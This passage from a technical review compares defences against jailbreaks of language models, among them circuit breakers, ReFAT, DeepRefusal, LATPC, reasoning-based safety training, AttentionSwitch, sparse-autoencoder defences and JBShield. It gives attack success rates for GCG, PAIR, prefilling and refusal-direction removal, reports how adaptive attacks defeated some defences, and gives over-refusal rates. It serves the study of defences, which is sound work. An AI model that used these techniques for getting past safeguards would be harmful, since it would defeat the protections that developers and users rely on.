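On Mistral-7B, the method also seems to depend little on where the harmful activations end up. When Zou and colleagues pushed them towards random vectors instead, one version had an average ASR of 6.1% over six attacks, compared with 7.0% for the standard loss, though they report that random targets reduced capability somewhat. On Llama-3-8B, the same version was less robust than the standard loss, at 9.7% compared with 2.5%. The choice of harmful training text also mattered. When the team trained separate Llama-3 models on six categories of harm, each resisted its own category best, and training on a narrow category such as cybercrime carried over less well to other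 categories than training on a broad one. Developers who use circuit breakers therefore need to anticipate the kinds of harm they want to prevent, though not the specific attacks.

### Circuit breakers compared with R2D2

Zou and colleagues tested the defence on HarmBench requests and checked the judge's verdicts by hand. Their results, as attack success rates in per cent, were:

| Attack | Mistral-7B | R2D2 | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
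|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Human-written | 77.4 | 14.2 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 93.4 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| TAP-Transfer | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Multilingual | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Input embeddings | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
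| Activation steering | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

On Mistral-7B, R2D2 did better than circuit breakers against GCG, the attack it trains on, and against the multilingual attack. It did much worse against PAIR and against TAP-Transfer, which reuses prompts from an automated search against another model. This fits Zou and colleagues' argument that adversarial fine-tuning protects mainly against the attack used in training. Circuit breakers still lead when only the six attacks that consist of a typed prompt are counted, with an average attack success rate of 11.0%, compared with 29.4% for R2D2.

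The Mistral results do not isolate the effect of the defence. Zou and colleagues added circuit breakers to Mistral-7B-Instruct, while their R2D2 model came from a different fine-tune that had only supervised training. Differences between these starting models could explain part of the gap in robustness and part of the gap on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, where R2D2 scored 6.00 and the model with circuit breakers 7.53. Zou and colleagues attribute R2D2's low score to adversarial training.

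The refusal-training baseline is weak. Zou and colleagues label the undefended Mistral model "refusal trained", but it gave harmful answers to 57.8% of requests even without an attack, and they write in the appendix that Mistral-7B "is not trained with refusal mechanisms". The model's average rate of harmful answers, 76.7%, is a fair starting point for measuring what circuit breakers add, but a poor measure of what refusal training can do.

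Llama-3-8B already had substantial refusal training, and circuit breakers reduced its average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8%. This is good evidence that the method improved on that training, at least against these attacks. The table doesn't include an adversarially trained Llama-3, so it can't show whether circuit breakers beat the stronger behavioural methods. Cygnet, a Llama-3 version that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling representations, averaged 0.8%. Outside researchers later broke circuit breakers with stronger attacks.

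Circuit breakers increased over-refusal modestly. On 500 non-toxic requests from real conversations, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3. R2D2 refused 10.6% of the same requests.

Zou and colleagues also tested circuit breakers outside text chat. In a model that reads images, an attack that optimises the image against the model's gradients succeeded 91.0% of the time without circuit breakers and 14.3% with them. In a model that operates software tools, forcing the reply to begin with a tool call produced harmful actions in 82% of cases without circuit breakers and 14% with them. The only other defence tested was a safety instruction in the prompt, which had almost no effect on the forced tool call and didn't help against the image attack.

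### How ReFAT works

ReFAT resembles refusal training, with one extra operation on the activations. Every four training steps, Yu and colleagues draw 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests and recompute the refusal direction at each layer. They keep recomputing it because fine-tuning changes the activations, and a direction from the original model might no longer match. Then, with probability p, they remove the direction while the model processes a batch of harmful requests, and train the model to refuse anyway. In the rest of the batches the model sees harmful requests with its activations intact. Harmless requests always keep their activations, and the model learns to answer them helpfully. The loss adds up these cases:

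$$\mathcal{L} = -\,p\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(y \mid x, \mathbf{H}-\mathbf{R})\big] - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(y \mid x, \mathbf{H})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u, \mathbf{H}_u)\big]$$

In this formula, x is a harmful request, y is a refusal, **H** is the activations and **R** is the refusal directions, while $x_u$ is a harmless request and $y_u$ is a helpful answer. Yu and colleagues chose p = 0.5 and removed the direction from roughly the last three quarters of the layers. They do not change the activations when the finished model runs.

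The study's refusal-training baseline is the same procedure with p set to zero. It uses the same 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests, taken from the circuit breakers' training data, and the same 150 harmless requests that sound harmful. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because the two models differ only in whether the direction was missing for part of the training.

ReFAT also requires little compute. Yu and colleagues count 1.5 forward passes (running the model) and one backward pass (computing gradients) per training step, compared with 11 of each for CAT and LAT, and 2,566 forward and six backward for R2D2. By these counts, ReFAT uses about a thousandth of R2D2's total passes and a ninth of CAT's or LAT's. Yu and colleagues report that ReFAT uses 1,700 times fewer total passes than R2D2, but that figure matches the ratio for forward passes alone.

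### Testing ReFAT on its own training attack

Yu and colleagues tested each model on 200 HarmBench and 200 AdvBench requests, using GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of human-written jailbreaks. They added a fifth attack, which removes the refusal direction from the model's activations. ReFAT performs nearly the same operation during training. The only difference they describe is that the attack then resets the direction to its average value on harmless requests, a step they left out of training to save time.

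Including that attack changes the comparison considerably. The averages below come from their published scores, in per cent:

| Model | Defence | Average of the four prompt attacks | Refusal direction removed | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Refusal training | 16.5 | 50.8 | 23.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | R2D2 | 12.4 | 43.9 | 18.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 9.2 | 36.5 | 14.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | LAT | 9.0 | 45.0 | 16.2 |
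| Llama-3-8B | ReFAT | 7.8 | 10.4 | 8.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Refusal training | 41.6 | 70.0 | 47.3 |
| Mistral-7B | R2D2 | 27.2 | 44.6 | 30.7 |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 27.0 | 67.2 | 35.1 |
| Mistral-7B | ReFAT | 18.4 | 21.1 | 18.9 |
| Gemma-7B | Refusal training | 26.5 | 44.2 | 30.0 |
| Gemma-7B | CAT | 12.0 | 64.4 | 22.5 |
| Gemma-7B | ReFAT | 9.2 | 18.8 | 11.1 |

On Llama-3-8B, ReFAT seems about half as vulnerable as LAT across all five attacks, with an average attack success rate of 8.3% compared with 16.2%. However, 6.9 points of that 7.9-point gap came from the one attack that ReFAT trains on. On the other four attacks, ReFAT averaged 7.8% and LAT 9.0%. LAT did better against GCG (9.1% compared with 13.3%) and AutoDAN, while ReFAT did much better against PAIR (11.5% compared with 20.7%).

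The fifth attack is a valid test of one threat, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the direction. But it cannot show that ReFAT generalises to attacks that were not used in its training. R2D2's low score against GCG in the circuit breakers study has the same limitation.

Yu and colleagues also lacked the computing resources to train their own LAT model, so they used the Llama-3-8B checkpoint that LAT's developers had released. Its training differed from that of their model in more than the perturbation, so the 1.2-point gap between the two does not show which method is better.

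ReFAT's advantage is clearer on the other models. On Mistral-7B, the four prompt attacks had an average success rate of 18.4% against ReFAT and 27.0% against CAT, which Yu and colleagues trained on the same data. On Gemma-7B, the rates were closer, at 9.2% and 12.0%. CAT's loss differs slightly, though, because it also lowers the probability of harmful answers.

Compared with plain refusal training, ReFAT cut the average success rate of the four attacks by more than half on all three models. This is strong evidence that perturbing the model during training helps, but weaker evidence for the interpretability finding, because CAT got most of the same benefit on Llama-3 and Gemma by searching for a perturbation numerically. The comparison did not include a run that removed random directions of the same size, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

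With no attack, the Llama-3 model trained with ReFAT gave harmful answers to 7.6% of requests, more than the 4.9% after refusal training. On XSTest, it answered 97.6% of harmless requests, slightly more than the original Llama-3. The training data included other examples from XSTest, which probably helped. On 5,700 ordinary exam questions, no ReFAT model refused more than six.

### DeepRefusal

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (September 2025) introduced DeepRefusal, a defence that builds on the same diagnosis as ReFAT but uses a different perturbation. DeepRefusal computes a single refusal direction before training, selects it by its effect on refusal, as Arditi and colleagues did, and then keeps it fixed.

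During training, the method selects each layer with probability 0.5 and each token position within a selected layer with probability 0.5. It therefore removes the direction at any given layer and position about a quarter of the time. The model has to refuse while parts of its usual refusal signal are repeatedly removed.

DeepRefusal also uses a technique from behavioural safety training. Some of its training examples contain the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, after which the model must switch to a refusal. Earlier researchers had proposed this "deep alignment" because ordinary refusal training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, so an attacker who gets past those words often gets the rest. Training used 2,000 harmful examples from the circuit breakers' data and about 4,500 harmless ones, and took 45 minutes on one A100.

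Its developers tested prefilling and two attacks that remove the refusal direction, and the defence trains on versions of both. The remaining attacks are a better test of generalisation: human-written jailbreaks, GCG and CodeAttack, a black-box attack unlike the training data. These are the average success rates over those three, in per cent:

| Model | Refusal training with harmful openings | Circuit breakers | LAT or CAT | DeepRefusal |
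|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 33.7 | 15.4 | 17.2 (LAT) | 0.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7.9 | 22.7 | 7.0 (CAT) | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.5 | 5.5 | not tested | 27.7 |
| Gemma-7B | 26.1 | 3.6 | not tested | 0.0 |

The column for refusal training with harmful openings is the important comparison because those models had the same training data as DeepRefusal but kept their refusal direction throughout. Removing the direction lowered the average attack success rate on all four models, often by a lot. On Mistral-7B, CodeAttack still succeeded against DeepRefusal 73.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% against circuit breakers, so the ranking of the two interpretability-derived defences depends on the model.

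In separate tests of the two ingredients on Llama-3-8B, GCG succeeded 50% of the time with either harmful openings or direction removal alone, and 2% of the time with both. Against CodeAttack, direction removal alone brought the success rate down to 5.2%, while harmful openings alone left it at 46.7%. The GCG figures come from only 100 requests, and repeated runs with different random seeds put DeepRefusal, circuit breakers and LAT within a few points of one another.

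Its developers also varied how they obtained the direction. GCG succeeded 68% of the time when they used a separate direction for each layer, and 14% of the time when they recomputed the direction during training, as ReFAT does. They had found that recomputed directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal. This comparison is the closest these studies come to the missing control for ReFAT, and it suggests that training works better when the direction has been shown to control refusal.

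*Beyond Surface Alignment* also conflicts with ReFAT's published results. It tested a version of ReFAT that recomputed the refusal direction, and an attack that removes that direction succeeded 75.8% of the time on Llama-3-8B. Yu and colleagues had reported 10.4% for ReFAT under a very similar attack. The tested version wasn't an exact copy of ReFAT, and the two teams used different judges and training mixes, but a gap that large suggests the method is sensitive to implementation details.

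DeepRefusal protected Llama-3-8B against attacks using the alternative refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues had found. Two versions of the attack succeeded 90.6% and 46.8% of the time on the original model. Both rates fell to zero after DeepRefusal, so training against one direction can protect against others. DeepRefusal also kept the success rate of plain harmful requests below 1% on Llama-3 in each of five languages other than English. However, these tests did not include GCG prompts, which were involved in ReFAT's known failures in other languages.

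Training Llama-3 with a higher probability of removal increased over-refusal, from 20.0% at a probability of 0 to 28.5% at 0.5 and 49.5% at 1. Raising the probability from 0.5 to 1 hardly improved robustness.

They report that circuit breakers reduced Llama-3's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 75.44 to 42.84, and suggest that meaningless output is the cause. The reported drop looks like a mistake, because their scores for circuit breakers on Llama-3 and Mistral are identical to two decimal places on both GSM8K and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They probably copied the Llama-3 entries from the Mistral row. Zou and colleagues measured 78.5 on GSM8K for Llama-3 with circuit breakers and 78.6 without.

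### LATPC and a second test of ReFAT

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration*, argue that ReFAT perturbs too much of the activation vector. Their method, LATPC, looks at each of the vector's dimensions separately. It takes the difference between activations on paired harmful and harmless requests, and keeps the 30% of dimensions where that difference varies least from pair to pair. Training then subtracts the average difference $\hat{\mathbf{D}}$ in those dimensions alone:

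$$\hat{\mathbf{H}} = \mathbf{H} - \lambda\, \mathbf{M} \odot \hat{\mathbf{D}}$$

The mask **M** is 1 for the selected dimensions and 0 for the others, ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, and λ is the strength of the change, here 0.6. As in ReFAT, the model learns to refuse harmful requests despite the change.

LATPC also has a run-time step. Small classifiers at several layers detect harmless requests that the model might mistake for harmful ones, and the method shifts their activations just far enough to look harmless. Yi and colleagues designed this step to reduce over-refusal, but it also had a large and inconsistent effect on robustness. They tested it with Adaptive Attack, a published automated attack that, despite its name, is a general method and was not built around each defence. The run-time step cut the attack's success rate from 67.9% to 13.8% on Llama-3-8B but raised it from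 10.7% to 26.4% on Mistral-7B. Much of LATPC's best result on Llama-3 therefore depends on the run-time step rather than on training on the refusal direction.

Searching for the perturbation worked about as well. On Llama-3-8B, the average attack success rate over five attacks on HarmBench requests was 6.1% for targeted LAT and 6.3% for LATPC. LATPC was slightly ahead on AdvBench, and the two tied at 7.5% on JailbreakBench. Yi and colleagues report that LATPC over-refused less, rejecting 26.2% of harmless requests that sound harmful, compared with 44.6% for targeted LAT. Elsewhere, the paper gives LATPC's rate as 36.2%, which would still be lower than LAT's but higher than ReFAT's 29.2%.

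Yi and colleagues also trained ReFAT themselves, and their scores are much less flattering than the original ones. The averages over their five attacks, in per cent, were:

| Model | Refusal training | ReFAT | LATPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 29.3 | 22.5 | 6.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.8 | 57.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 20.1 | 14.2 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.4 | 52.8 | 42.4 |

ReFAT did better than refusal training on two models and worse on the other two. On Mistral-7B, where Yu and colleagues had reported one of their largest gains, PAIR succeeded 72.3% of the time against this version of ReFAT, compared with 21.8% in their own tests. The attacks and settings were not identical, and researchers promoting a competing method have little reason to tune an older one carefully. The same doubt applies to the baselines in all of these papers, including the behavioural ones.

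Yi and colleagues left out attack success rates for circuit breakers because the defended model so often answered with repeated or meaningless text. Their tables therefore don't show how LATPC ranks against circuit breakers, the best-known defence of this kind.

### Newer behavioural methods

The behavioural baselines in these tables are mostly from 2024, and behavioural safety training has changed since then. Many newer methods train a model to reason about a request before answering it. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes one such method, deliberative alignment, in which the model learns to reason over explicit safety principles. The training is still based only on text, although that text may now include the reasoning.

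In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) explain why this might help. They found that models trained to refuse often have the knowledge to handle unfamiliar jailbreaks but don't use it consistently. They think training on direct refusals encourages a model to rely on superficial cues, while reasoning forces it to draw on what it knows. ReFAT is based on a similar assumption, that a model has information about harm that its usual refusals don't use.

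*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) compares small models trained this way with the same models after ordinary instruction tuning. The success rate of the PAIR attack fell from 88% to 68% on Llama 3.2 1B and from 68% to 18% on Qwen 2.5 7B. These results don't include a comparison with a defence trained on activations.

Intent-FT trains a model to state the intention behind a request before it replies. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (August 2025), Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria trained models on 500 harmless prompts and only 100 adversarial ones. A larger model wrote out the hidden intention and a safe reply for each adversarial prompt, and the harmless prompts used the same format. On Llama-3.1-8B, Intent-FT cut PAIR's success rate from 88% to 19% and Adaptive Attack's from 90% to 7%. With ordinary safety fine-tuning, the rates were 98% and 92%.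 On Qwen-2.5-7B, Intent-FT cut PAIR's success rate from 99% to 22%, but Adaptive Attack's only from 99% to 49%. Yeo and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the judge gave the answer the maximum harmfulness score of 10, so the rates would probably be higher under a looser standard. Their main comparison includes safety prompts and other kinds of fine-tuning, but no defence derived from interpretability.

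Removing the refusal direction computed from an Intent-FT model stopped refusals less effectively than removing the one computed from the original model. But an attacker could still often jailbreak the Intent-FT model by subtracting its direction more forcefully or by using the original model's direction. DeepRefusal resisted this kind of attack better. On Llama-3-8B, removing the original model's direction succeeded only 0.4% of the time. The two studies used different models and judges, but training on the refusal direction seems to protect better than Intent-FT against attackers who can edit activations.

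At least one paper introducing a newer behavioural method compares it with circuit breakers. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) introduced TARS, which begins with light fine-tuning on examples of reasoning and continues with reinforcement learning. The reward depends on how safe the final answer is for harmful prompts, and on how helpful it is for harmless ones, including those that only sound harmful. When Kim and colleagues trained on harmful prompts alone, the model stopped reasoning and began refusing harmless requests too.

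Kim and colleagues report that TARS gave a better trade-off between safety and over-refusal than circuit breakers, even though their model had 1.5 billion parameters and the models with circuit breakers had about eight billion. They measured safety as the average over GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and a persuasion-based attack called PAP, and over-refusal on XSTest. This result counts against the idea that training on internal representations is inherently more robust, but the comparison is not controlled because the models differ in family, size and training data. The GCG attack also differed for reasoning models, where Kim and colleagues aimed it at the start of the reasoning because aiming it at the final answer would have taken too much computing. A failed attack on the reasoning may therefore be weaker evidence of robustness than a failed attack on the answer.

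TARS also increased the separation between harmful and harmless prompts in the model's internal representations, although its reward did not use those representations. This is another case where training on text produced an internal change that interpretability researchers would want.

Other studies include both kinds of defence without settling which is better. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025) uses circuit breakers, a related method called RepBend and a reasoning-trained defence called Rational as baselines on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It uses released checkpoints for all three, so their training data differ as well as their methods. *Mood Matters* (2026) tests how much a defence depends on the grammatical form of a request. Deep alignment, the output-trained method that DeepRefusal borrows from, reduced the largest gap in attack success between phrasings only from 25% to 19%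 on Gemma-2 9B. Circuit breakers worked well on harmful requests phrased as commands, but other phrasings mostly triggered an ordinary refusal instead. This counts against the claim that circuit breakers respond to harmful content however an attacker elicits it. The two results can't be ranked because the circuit breakers were on Llama and Mistral models.

Behavioural methods now reach the maximum score on some older benchmarks. *SAVeR²* (November 2026), a reasoning-based method, raised the safety score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking on the WildJailbreak benchmark from 84% to 100%. No rival can score higher on that fixed set of prompts, so only attacks optimised against the models themselves could show which defence is stronger.

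Researchers have also applied training on activations to reasoning models. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) studied versions of Llama and Qwen that had become more likely to answer harmful requests after training on long reasoning examples. Disabling neurons that mattered for reasoning but not for a set of safety examples made the models safer, while disabling 20% of neurons at random did not. They conclude that reasoning training hides the earlier safety behaviour without erasing it. The models may instead have become worse at writing harmful answers because their reasoning was impaired, and the random control doesn't rule this out.

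SafeReAct, a defence by Li and colleagues, trains the full model to match the disabled model's activations on harmful prompts while keeping its own activations on reasoning problems. It uses the same changing weights as circuit breakers, but it sets a specific target for the activations on harmful prompts and needs no example answers. Li and colleagues report better safety on four reasoning models with no loss of reasoning performance. They contrast it with SafeChain, a behavioural approach that retrains the model on more than 50,000 harmful prompts paired with safe reasoning. They say SafeChain clearly reduces the model's other abilities.

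## Benchmark results for defences that read or steer activations at run time

Run-time defences leave a model's weights unchanged, unlike circuit breakers, ReFAT and similar methods. Some only read the activations, and block a prompt or stop an answer when a score passes a threshold. The probes that some companies run on deployed models work this way, as does Yin and colleagues' detector. Others steer the activations so that the model itself refuses.

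A detector affects a harmless conversation only when a false alarm blocks the answer. Steering often applies to every prompt, so it can make ordinary answers worse. Both defences protect only models that the developer hosts, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

### AttentionSwitch

The newest of these defences, from November 2026, turns attention heads up or down. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, multiply the whole output **o** of a selected head by a single number α at each token of the prompt:

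$$\hat{\mathbf{o}} = \alpha\,\mathbf{o}, \qquad \alpha = \exp\left[\log 5 \cdot \tanh\left(\frac{\tilde{\mathbf{q}}^{\top}\mathbf{w}}{\sqrt{d}} + b\right)\right]$$

Here $\tilde{\mathbf{q}}$ is the head's d-dimensional query, the vector used to determine which tokens the head attends to, rescaled to a standard size. **w** and b are learned. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, α lies between one fifth and five. It can weaken a head on one prompt and strengthen the same head on another. Training selects 20% of the heads and learns their scaling at the same time, while the model's own weights stay frozen.

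AttentionSwitch's training loss raises the probability of a refusal on harmful prompts and of the model's original answer on harmless ones. This is essentially the loss used in refusal training, so the defence can act on internal components without any finding about what they do. Obidov and colleagues also tried selecting heads with ASGuard, an earlier defence that identifies the heads vulnerable to jailbreaks. Selecting heads through training worked best. On average across five models, AttentionSwitch rejected 96.6% of attacks with those heads, 94.7% with the heads selected using ASGuard, and 92.3% when it scaled all heads.

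AttentionSwitch was trained on only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. It was tested on 2,115 harmful prompts of nine types, six of them absent from training. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the rejection rate from 87.47% to 99.57%, but wrong refusals on XSTest also rose, from 7.6% to 13.2%. The gain was larger on OpenChat-3.5, where rejections rose from 43.2% to 91.6% and wrong refusals hardly changed. MMLU scores stayed about the same on average.

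Obidov and colleagues then reran GCG and PAIR against the defended models, which they had trained this time without any examples of jailbreaks. These are the shares of attacks rejected, in per cent:

| Model | GCG: undefended | GCG: AttentionSwitch | GCG: DDPO | PAIR: undefended | PAIR: AttentionSwitch | PAIR: DDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.6 | 98.3 | 95.3 | 71.5 | 78.3 | 73.2 |
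| DeepSeek-7B | 58.3 | 71.5 | 67.2 | 37.9 | 72.3 | 66.4 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 35.3 | 87.7 | 79.2 | 30.2 | 75.3 | 70.6 |
| Vicuna-13B | 71.9 | 90.2 | 87.2 | 47.2 | 92.3 | 76.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 91.5 | 97.0 | 97.5 | 57.9 | 89.4 | 81.3 |

AttentionSwitch averaged 85.2%, compared with 59.2% for the undefended models. On Llama, however, its advantage over the undefended model against PAIR is small enough to be due to chance, although it rejected about 99% of PAIR prompts on the same model in the static test. Both attacks are generic and were not adapted to exploit the scaling of heads, so they do not meet the standard that Nasr and colleagues call for.

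DDPO, another run-time defence from the same team, adds a learned embedding to the input of one intermediate layer and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Its results were the closest to AttentionSwitch's in this test. In the static test with 30 training prompts, it rejected 96.0% of attacks on average, almost as many as AttentionSwitch, but it lowered Llama's MMLU score from 53.1 to 42.7.

### Passing activations through a sparse autoencoder

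In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) insert a ready-made SAE at one intermediate layer, without choosing features to strengthen or weaken. The SAE reconstructs each activation from a few active features, and later layers receive the reconstruction instead of the original. They hope this compression removes the fine detail that an optimised attack depends on.

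They tested six models with 2 billion to 70 billion parameters on about 218 HarmBench prompts each, running GCG for 500 steps against the version under test. The average attack success rate was 59.4% without the SAE and 23.2% with it. The results for individual models, in per cent, are less straightforward:

| Model | Undefended, plain request | Undefended, GCG | With SAE, plain request | With SAE, GCG |
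|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 13.8 | 53.2 | 8.3 | 23.9 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 29.6 | 77.3 | 1.8 | 38.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 52.8 | 74.8 | 33.5 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8 | 49.5 | 26.1 | 14.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.6 | 43.1 | 10.1 | 5.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6 | 53.2 | 16.1 | 16.1 |

On the last three models, the optimised attack (GCG) succeeded no more often than a plain harmful request. An attacker can always send the plain request, so these low scores show that GCG was working badly and probably understate how vulnerable the defended models are. On Llama-3.1-8B, the SAE even made plain harmful requests succeed more often.

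Saiyed and colleagues argue that the defence does not work by hiding gradients, because gradients still pass through the SAE. But they also found that the attack's optimisation stagnated. When they increased the attack from 500 to 1,500 steps on 50 prompts, the success rate of prompts tuned on the defended Llama and then moved to the undefended one rose from 24% to 64%, so 500 steps had been too few to find strong prompts. The longer runs they describe measured only transfer between the two versions, not how well a longer attack works on the defended model itself.

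Stronger compression blocked more transferred attacks. On Gemma-2 9B, prompts tuned on the undefended model succeeded 0.9% of the time when the SAE kept an average of 11 features active, and 21.2% when it kept 310. Heavy compression may also discard information the model needs for ordinary work, but Saiyed and colleagues report no capability benchmark to test this. On a separate set of 1,500 fixed jailbreak prompts, the measured benefit depended on the judge. The average success rate fell from 23.2% to 16.0% with HarmBench's classifier, but only from 44.8% to 41.4% with WildGuard.

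### Steering selected SAE features

CC-Delta uses an SAE more selectively. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, take a harmful request on its own and the same request inside a jailbreak prompt, and compare the SAE features on the words that the two share. Statistical tests pick out the features that shift consistently. At run time, the defence moves those features back:

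$$\mathbf{z}' = \mathbf{z} + \lambda\,(\mathbf{m} \odot \boldsymbol{\Delta}) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \lambda\, W_{\mathrm{dec}}(\mathbf{m} \odot \boldsymbol{\Delta})$$

The vector **z** holds the features, **Δ** is the average difference between the plain and jailbroken versions, **m** selects the features to change, and λ is the strength. The matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ turns features back into activations. As the second equation shows, the procedure amounts to adding one fixed vector to the residual stream. Developers need the SAE to find that vector but not to run the defence.

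Assogba and colleagues selected features using five jailbreak templates and tested four models on 12 fixed attacks. Their safety score is 100 minus the average StrongREJECT harmfulness score. Their utility score averages MMLU, a test of instruction-following called IFEval, and a rating of fluency. The table gives safety first and utility second, with CC-Delta at the strongest setting that costs no more than 10 points on any of the three utility measures:

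| Model | Undefended | Safety reminder in the prompt | CC-Delta | Circuit breakers | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 53.9 / 74.2 | 60.1 / 74.8 | 63.3 / 70.7 | 83.2 / 34.6 | 91.3 / 65.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 56.2 / 84.4 | 63.8 / 84.2 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 87.4 / 36.8 | 99.3 / 60.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 / 84.2 | 77.3 / 84.2 | 74.1 / 80.3 | 74.3 / 84.4 | 99.8 / 35.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 / 84.7 | 64.1 / 85.1 | 70.4 / 79.5 | 86.2 / 50.7 | 79.5 / 83.1 |

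At this setting, LAT beat CC-Delta on both scores on Qwen, and a few sentences reminding the model to behave responsibly beat CC-Delta on both scores on Llama. CC-Delta can reach safety scores of about 99 at full strength, but the models then lose more than half their utility.

The low utility of circuit breakers is partly an artefact of how they were tested. Assogba and colleagues rated fluency on replies to harmful prompts, where circuit breakers are expected to produce meaningless text. Fluency fell to almost zero on three of the four models, which accounts for most of the lost utility. But some of the damage was real, since instruction-following on Gemma-2 9B fell by 46 points. Assogba and colleagues also trained the circuit breakers for 500 steps, compared with 150 in the original study.

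CC-Delta compares better with other kinds of steering. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds an average difference computed directly from the activations, without an SAE. On Llama, CAA could not improve safety within the 10-point limit. CC-Delta also did better than CAA on all four models under adaptive PAIR attacks, with the same limit for both methods. An SAE therefore seems to help find a good steering vector.

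OpenAI's Moderation API, a text-only classifier used as a filter, scored higher than CC-Delta on every model in both tests. It brought safety against the 12 fixed attacks to between 79 and 84 when it screened the prompts. Against PAIR, it reached 36 to 43 when it screened the answers, while CC-Delta reached 25 to 36 within the 10-point limit. Assogba and colleagues assumed that the filter left utility unchanged and subtracted nothing for harmless prompts it might block. When they allowed CC-Delta to lose up to 25 points on any utility measure, its safety score against PAIR rose to between 34 and 68, above the filter's on three of the four models.

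It is also doubtful how much CC-Delta helps explain the model's behaviour. On Llama, the highest-ranked feature responds to text about restrictions on free speech, which seems relevant, but others in the top 25 have descriptions involving musicians or healthy drinks. Assogba and colleagues acknowledge that explaining the model's behaviour through individual features remains difficult. All 25 features were weaker inside a jailbreak than in the plain request. The method restores signals that jailbreaks suppress, but what most of those signals represent is unknown.

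### JBShield and its re-test

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) both reads and steers activations. It computes one direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones and another that separates jailbreaks from plain harmful requests. If a prompt's activations match both directions closely enough, it flags the prompt, then strengthens the first signal and weakens the second so that the model can write a safe reply. Across five models and nine attacks, it reduced the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%.

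That test favoured the defence. Derya and Sunar (2026) point out in *Revisiting JBShield* that the detector uses a separate layer and direction for each family of attacks, which assumes that the defender knows which family to expect. Zhang and colleagues had also tested JBShield against adaptive versions of GCG and reported an attack success rate of 0% on Llama-3-8B. Derya and Sunar found neither a detailed description of that attack nor any public code for it, so they developed their own. Their attack had full access to the model and the defence, and could run for up to 600 steps on each of 100 HarmBench requests.

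The results, published in May 2026, were very different. The attack's success rate against the detector was 53.4%, rising to 64.1% after recalibration with a different number of examples. With the steering stage, the rates were 30.7% and 38.0%. These percentages exclude requests for which the attack produced no candidate prompt. Of all 100 requests, the attack beat the detector on 47 before recalibration and 59 after it.

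Derya and Sunar then built a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers, and computes

$$M(x) = \min_{c}\sqrt{\big(\mathbf{f}(x)-\boldsymbol{\mu}_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma_c^{-1}\big(\mathbf{f}(x)-\boldsymbol{\mu}_c\big)}$$

Here $\mathbf{f}(x)$ is the list of 15 numbers for prompt x, and c is one of two reference groups, harmless prompts or openly harmful ones. Each group has a mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}_c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$, which describes how the numbers vary together. A high M means that the prompt resembles neither group, and RTV flags it. Openly harmful requests resemble the second group, so the model itself has to refuse them. RTV needs no examples of jailbreaks, and its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags about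 5% of ordinary prompts.

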